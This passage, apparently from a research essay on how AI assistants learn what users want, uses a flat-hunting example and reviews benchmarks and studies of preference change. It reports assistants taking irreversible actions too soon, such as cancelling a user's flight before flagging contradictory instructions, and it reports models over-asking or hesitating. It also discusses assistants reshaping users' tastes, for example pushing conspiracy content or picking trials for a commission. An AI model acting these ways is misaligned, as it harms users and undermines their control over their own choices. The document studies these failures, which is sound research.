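| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Impossible, with a second choice | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
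| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, satisfied every preference in only about a quarter of shopping tasks and a fifth of travel tasks. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, though that result rests on only about 35 of them. In travel, impossible preferences were about as hard as triggered ones, or harder, for most models. Catalogue size is one likely reason for the difference. The shop had more than a million products, so a model could easily finish without mentioning the one feature that mattered, while the travel tasks had about 14 options for each booking.

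The models rarely gave users much to react to. On shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent an average of about two messages per task. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before every step did not reliably help. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it often ran out of turns, and its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 96% to 23%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

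General questions can't uncover a triggered preference, because the simulated user deflects them until the assistant names the specific feature. An assistant searching for flats should therefore mention facts the user didn't ask about, especially those that differ between the remaining flats. A user may not know that she cares about morning sun until she reads that one bedroom faces east. The assistant shouldn't list every fact about every flat, since long lists have drawbacks too. Some facts also mean little to the user until she has lived with them, so when she reads that there is a bar downstairs, her reaction may be a real preference or only a guess.

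Once the user has revised her request a few times, the assistant also has to track which version is current. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with known answers and spread each one over a conversation. A scripted user revealed details gradually, corrected earlier details, or began with a related task and then switched. By the last turn, the model had all the information it needed to solve the original problem.

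GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of school mathematics problems when it saw them whole, and 80.5% after six such changes. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% on web searches and from 86% to 80% on programming. Most of the drop in mathematics came from switching tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% when the changes were all switches and 97.0% when they were all corrected details. In a separate test on database queries, restating everything the user currently wanted at every turn raised its accuracy after a switch from 65% to 75%. Its accuracy was 80% when it saw the whole problem.

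An assistant should therefore have little trouble when a user raises her budget by £50. But if she decides after two weeks to share a house instead of renting alone, it may still look for one-bedroom flats. The assistant can reduce this risk by keeping a short written summary of her current wishes that she can correct. However, the scripted users always knew their final request. If a user has changed her mind because of a bad viewing, a clean summary may hide how easily she could change it back.

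### Settling too soon

An assistant that follows every change can still commit prematurely, for example by reading "I need somewhere I can rest" as a request for quiet and searching only quiet streets. By the formula, commitment is premature when the assistant settles on a reading even though an available question, example or trial would have had a net benefit. Settling quickly can be right, as signing at once was for a two-month stay, but over a year it leaves her 23.4 worse off.

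Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked inside a language model for signs of early settling. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for evidence. At each step, they compared the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, across the ten runs. When the hidden states at the fourth step were more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of −0.35).

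The measure can show that a model has settled, but not whether it settled too soon. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Much of the similarity came from the runs finding the same documents, and the correlation disappeared once Mehta and Datta accounted for the documents' full text. Telling the model to commit to a strategy reduced the variability of its behaviour by 28% compared with adding neutral text of the same length, but did not improve its accuracy.

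The same caution applies to a developer who tests an assistant by running it several times. An assistant that recommends a quiet flat ten times out of ten may have misread the user's message the same way each time. It is better to check whether the shortlist includes a flat for each plausible reading of the message. Passing this check wouldn't prove that the assistant had waited long enough, but a shortlist with only quiet streets would be a clear warning that it hadn't.

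### Which mistake do assistants make?

In Li and colleagues' tests, models mostly erred by hesitating. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, using 263 pairs of tasks for assistants that use software tools. In one task of each pair, the assistant should go ahead. In the other, it should refuse or ask first because of a single change, such as a missing detail, a tool that fails or two sources that disagree.

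On average, 17 models handled 80.6% of the first kind of task correctly and 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Opus was the only model that was better at holding back than at going ahead. Being good at tasks did not make a model good at stopping, and within a typical model, success on one task of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other.

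Some of the failures were hard to undo. In one task, a user asks the assistant to cancel her flight and book another, but her instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An assistant could make the same mistake for someone moving flat by giving notice on her furnished room before checking that the new landlord has accepted her.

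Several differences between the two studies may explain their opposite results. Li and colleagues set out the problem on one page, and two of the four responses they offered were kinds of question, which may have encouraged models to look for a reason to ask. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to notice the problem itself while doing a job. When the problem came up during the work, the model had already seen the evidence and carried on in 74% of failures. The studies also tested different models, and none of Liu and colleagues' models was as recent as GPT-6 Astra. A model may therefore ask too much in conversation and too little once it has started work. In that case, an assistant might ask the user many questions about her tastes, then pay a deposit despite a clause in the lease that she would have hated.

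The two errors also do different amounts of harm. Suppose a needless question does the user 0.1 units of harm. If the assistant misreads her while drawing up a shortlist, having to correct it might do 0.2 units, so a question that would settle the matter is worth asking only if the assistant is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If it misreads her before signing a year's lease, the harm is 72 units, and a question is worth asking if it lowers the chance of the wrong lease by just 0.14 percentage points. The assistant should therefore act much more readily when the user can easily correct the result.

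Liu and colleagues found little sign that models make this distinction. In tasks where they should have held back, models refused or asked 63% of the time if the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of the time if it only involved producing a report. Developers can't rely on a model to become more careful just before a deposit or a signature, so the confirmation rules that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic impose on their assistants are still useful. But a confirmation only helps if the user knows what she wants. If she can't tell whether the lease suits her, her answer to "Shall I go ahead?" will also be 60% accurate.

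Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who make asking look less burdensome and more informative than it is. They answer at once, never lose patience, and don't quit when the assistant asks too many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize questions by the word, and Wang and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question, but neither penalty is based on observing people get annoyed. Human reviewers agreed with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That is a reasonable check on whether the simulated user applies a known preference correctly, but it can't show whether it learns a new one as a person would.

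Simulated users also can't try living in a home. Their preferences are set in advance, whether they can state them at once, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, or only when the right words appear, as in DiscoverLLM and *ACCORD*. They can't learn anything from a trial that they couldn't learn from a description, so none of these tests would reward an assistant for suggesting one. Kim and colleagues did test their method on people, but each person used it for only about 15 minutes, on pieces of writing. To find out whether an assistant helped someone choose a home, researchers would have to ask that person again after a winter there.

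## When the assistant shapes the taste it is trying to find

A user who has spent a winter in the quiet district may say that she likes it there. But the assistant chose where she spent her first month, and that month may have given her a taste as well as revealed one. The argument has three steps:

1. The assistant picks much of what the user sees and tries.
2. What she sees and tries affects what she comes to like.
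3. So her later approval does not by itself show that the assistant found a taste she already had.

An assistant that draws up the shortlist and books the trial clearly influences which streets she gets to know, although she can still find others on a rental site or through a colleague. It is harder to show that exposure also changes what she likes, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

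### Prices with an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on this. In one, 55 business students said whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Their prices made sense relative to each other, but how much they offered depended on an arbitrary number.

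The effect persisted with experience. In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant noise, and some considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50. They then named their lowest price nine times, and often had to listen again. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, with no sign that the gap was closing.

The first price also influenced people more than later ones. Some people saw starting prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, and others saw them in reverse order. For the last noise, people who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, even though they had just seen a price of 10 cents, while those who started at 10 asked for 45.

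The starting prices may not have changed how much people disliked the noise. When 90 participants ranked it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, their starting price made no detectable difference to the ranking. But an opening question about a trade-off did change how much noise people would accept. Those who first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a vinegary drink would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid drinking it, while those who first considered three minutes would put up with 162. So if the assistant begins by asking whether the user would accept a 40-minute journey for a quiet street, it may lengthen the journey she is willing to make without changing how much she likes quiet.

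Later attempts to reproduce the price effects had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to set a starting price for a bottle of wine. Those with high numbers then asked for €6.07 and those with low numbers for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one reported failure doesn't count against the original, because that team's results were entirely consistent with it.

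Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 19 studies that used real payments. Starting prices had no effect when people could see that the number was random, but they had a sizeable effect when it was informative or might have seemed so. Social security numbers belong with those that might have seemed informative, since about a third of the participants in one study thought theirs were. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on many kinds of judgement, likewise finds a large effect overall but a smaller one or none for random numbers.

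These results make it doubtful that an arbitrary number can change what a flat is worth to the user. They are less reassuring about an assistant's suggestions, because the user has good reason to think them informative.

### Liking what one has picked

Choosing something may also make a person like it more. In an experimental design that psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. People typically rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower.

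In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that this gap could appear even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose the user rates two flats 6 out of 10, but her ratings are rough, and accurate ones would be 6.5 and 5.5. She will probably choose the flat she likes more. If her next ratings are accurate, they will differ by a point, and it will look as though choosing had changed her mind.

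*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) shows that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated. It adds that the gap also appears when people choose blind, so that their choices cannot reflect what they already liked. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled experiments designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

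An assistant that lets the user pick which district to try first may therefore give the chosen district a small advantage. The size of that advantage is unknown for homes, since rating an object again after one choice is very different from living somewhere for a year.

A trial may not settle the matter either. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. If street life is like that for the user, what the assistant tells her about it could influence her opinion as much as the month she spends there.

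### What her approval is worth

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that quiet suited her from the start, in which case she will certainly be content after the trial. If it did not suit her, there is a chance g that she will come to like it anyway. When she says she is content, the probability that quiet suited her all along is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4g)

If a trial can only reveal a taste, g is 0 and her approval settles the question. If g is 0.5, half the people who didn't already have a taste for the district come to like it during the trial, so her approval raises the probability that she already had that taste only from 0.6 to 0.75. If everyone comes to like wherever they are put, the probability stays at 0.6. A complaint is more informative than praise here, because she disliked the district despite any effect the trial had on her taste.

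### Which version of her should judge

One could reply that if she has come to like the flat, the assistant has done her no harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how much depends on accepting that reply. In an assistance game, the parameter θ that describes what the user wants is usually fixed. In their model, the assistant's action a can change it along with the state of the world s, according to a rule

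T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that gives the probability of each next state and next taste. Each θ has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently. If no plan is best under every taste she could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first showing is worth −100 to him but makes him a believer, and each later showing is worth +100. An assistant that maximizes the sum of his rewards, as he feels them at the time, will convert him if it has at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome, such as a teacher getting a reluctant child to love reading, so the mathematics alone can't separate good influence from bad.

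Suppose the user choosing a flat mildly likes quiet at first, but a month in the lively district would permanently make her love street life. The table shows the value of a month in each place.

| | Quiet | Lively | Neutral lodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her starting taste | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| With the taste she would acquire | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Without the assistant, she would stay in neutral lodging and keep her starting taste. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a plan. Applied to her year, they give these results:

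| How the assistant scores the year | Best plan |
|---|---|
| By her taste at the start | Quiet (84, against 48 for lively) |
| By her taste in each month as it comes | Lively (103, against 84 for quiet) |
| By her taste at the end | Lively (108, against 84 for quiet) |
| By the taste she would have had without the assistant | Quiet |
| By her taste in each month, without changing how it develops | Quiet |
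| By the coming month alone | Quiet |
| By one taste that the designer selects | Depends on the designer |
| No taste she might have may do worse than without the assistant | Neutral lodging |

Anyone who says that no harm was done is judging by the taste she ended up with. Carroll and colleagues call this rule "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores what she wanted at every earlier point. They think the usual method of training language models, which relies on people's ratings of finished answers, is similar.

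Judging by the user's starting taste can lock them into it, though it looks safer. A therapy chatbot that learned a user's wishes while he endorsed unhealthy thoughts might keep encouraging those thoughts. Judging by the starting taste can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

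Looking only one step ahead prevents some kinds of influence but rewards others, such as clickbait, which works immediately but reduces trust later. The rule in the last row protects every version of the user, but leaves her in lodging that neither version likes best. Neutral lodging is worth 72 to both versions, whereas a year in quiet lodging would be worth only 36 to the person she might become, and a year in lively lodging only 48 to the person she is now.

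Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, even if the assistant knows all the user's possible tastes and how they change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose tastes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build on this model in *Constructive Alignment*. They consider influence on people's preferences unavoidable and often good, and object that a rule that always permits inaction will usually recommend it. They propose that the assistant pursue the user's well-being without setting her immediate wants against her deeper values, leaving her to regret the result, changing her preferences too much or too fast, or worsening her factual errors.

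They measure influence by comparing her expected preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Suppose her chance of choosing the lively district would have stayed at 0.4, but under the assistant's plan it is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in successive months. The differences add up to 0.6, so a total budget of 0.5 would rule the plan out.

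Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing choices in this way when nobody can observe the preferences behind them. But a user who had always liked street life but took three months to notice could produce the same figures. The limit would then stop the assistant from helping her discover her taste.

Their remaining rule is that when estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, the system should preserve her future options instead of committing strongly to what may be the wrong objective. The less confident the system is, the more weight it should give this rule. The rule also protects her capacity to form new views, so an assistant that showed her only frightening news about the lively district would break it even if every flat there stayed available.

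This is sensible advice for the first months, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula and do not say how much confidence is enough. The assistant's confidence can also come from its own influence. If it treats her approval as proof when the true probability is 0.75, it will stop protecting the other district too early. It should discount approval it helped produce.

### A cat that stays a cat

DiscoverLLM, a method that trains language models to help users find out what they want, assumes that those wants are already fixed. In the simulation that Kim and colleagues built, the assistant can help a user discover her wants but cannot lead her to new ones, and she never abandons a want once she discovers it.

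A simulated user might want a tabby cat in her story but not know it yet. She will never come to want a dog, however many drafts about dogs the assistant offers, but a real person might grow fond of the dog and keep it.

Kim and colleagues argue that their simulation partly imitates users who form their preferences during a conversation, since a simulated user who can mention only what the assistant has raised appears to be doing the same. But the simulated user's underlying preferences can't change, so training never penalises a model for changing them. A model that scores well may be good at discovery, persuasion or both, and only tests with real people could show which.

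### Two assistants, two contented users

If the same user lived through the same year twice, with a different assistant each time, one assistant might book her a month in the quiet district and the other a month in the lively district. Each time, she might sign a lease in the district where she stayed and be content there after a year.

We can't tell from her contentment alone whether either assistant made a mistake. Suppose each version of her now spends a fair amount of time in the other district. If both then prefer the lively one, the first assistant stopped looking too soon, and she was content only because she had nothing to compare her district with. If both find the districts equally good, either lease was fine. If each still prefers the district where she started, she has probably formed a different taste in each life, and there may never have been a single right answer.

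In that last case, neither assistant was wrong just because the other reached a different result. The two versions of her may still agree on some things, such as sleeping through the night and seeing friends every week. If one life is clearly worse by those standards, both versions have a reason to regret it. An assistant can also be at fault for how it acted, for example by hiding the other district, choosing the first trial to earn a commission, or telling her it had found her "true" taste when it had only tested one.

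No user can start in both districts, but a developer could randomly assign each consenting user to start in the quiet or the lively one, then let everyone try both. If 80% of those who start in the quiet district choose it, compared with 50% of those who start in the lively one, then the starting point determined the choice for at least about 30 in 100 users, though the developer still couldn't tell which of them had ended up in the wrong district.

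### Safeguards for one user

Varied trials let the user compare options. In the lease calculation, spending a month in each district left her 6.6 worse off over the year than a single trial that settled the question. That loss is reasonable if the assistant has real doubts about her first reaction. The order may still matter, as it did with the three noises. If the assistant chose the first district by a coin toss she could see, she would at least know that it was not a recommendation, and the wine experiment suggests that people can ignore a number they know to be random.

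Telling her why each flat is on the list works similarly, and the assistant can also say who pays it and what it left out. Disclosure will do less to limit influence that comes from habit, because a user who knows why the assistant sent her to a street can still grow attached to the baker on the corner.

A break clause after three months helps her little if she has seen nothing else by then, so the assistant should arrange a few nights in the other district before the deadline. It should also ask more than whether she is happy. Before the first trial, she could write down what she hopes for, such as unbroken sleep and two evenings a week with friends. At the review, the assistant can show her that list and ask whether she still agrees with it. Her earlier hopes then inform the decision without determining it, and if she crosses something out, the assistant can ask what changed her mind.
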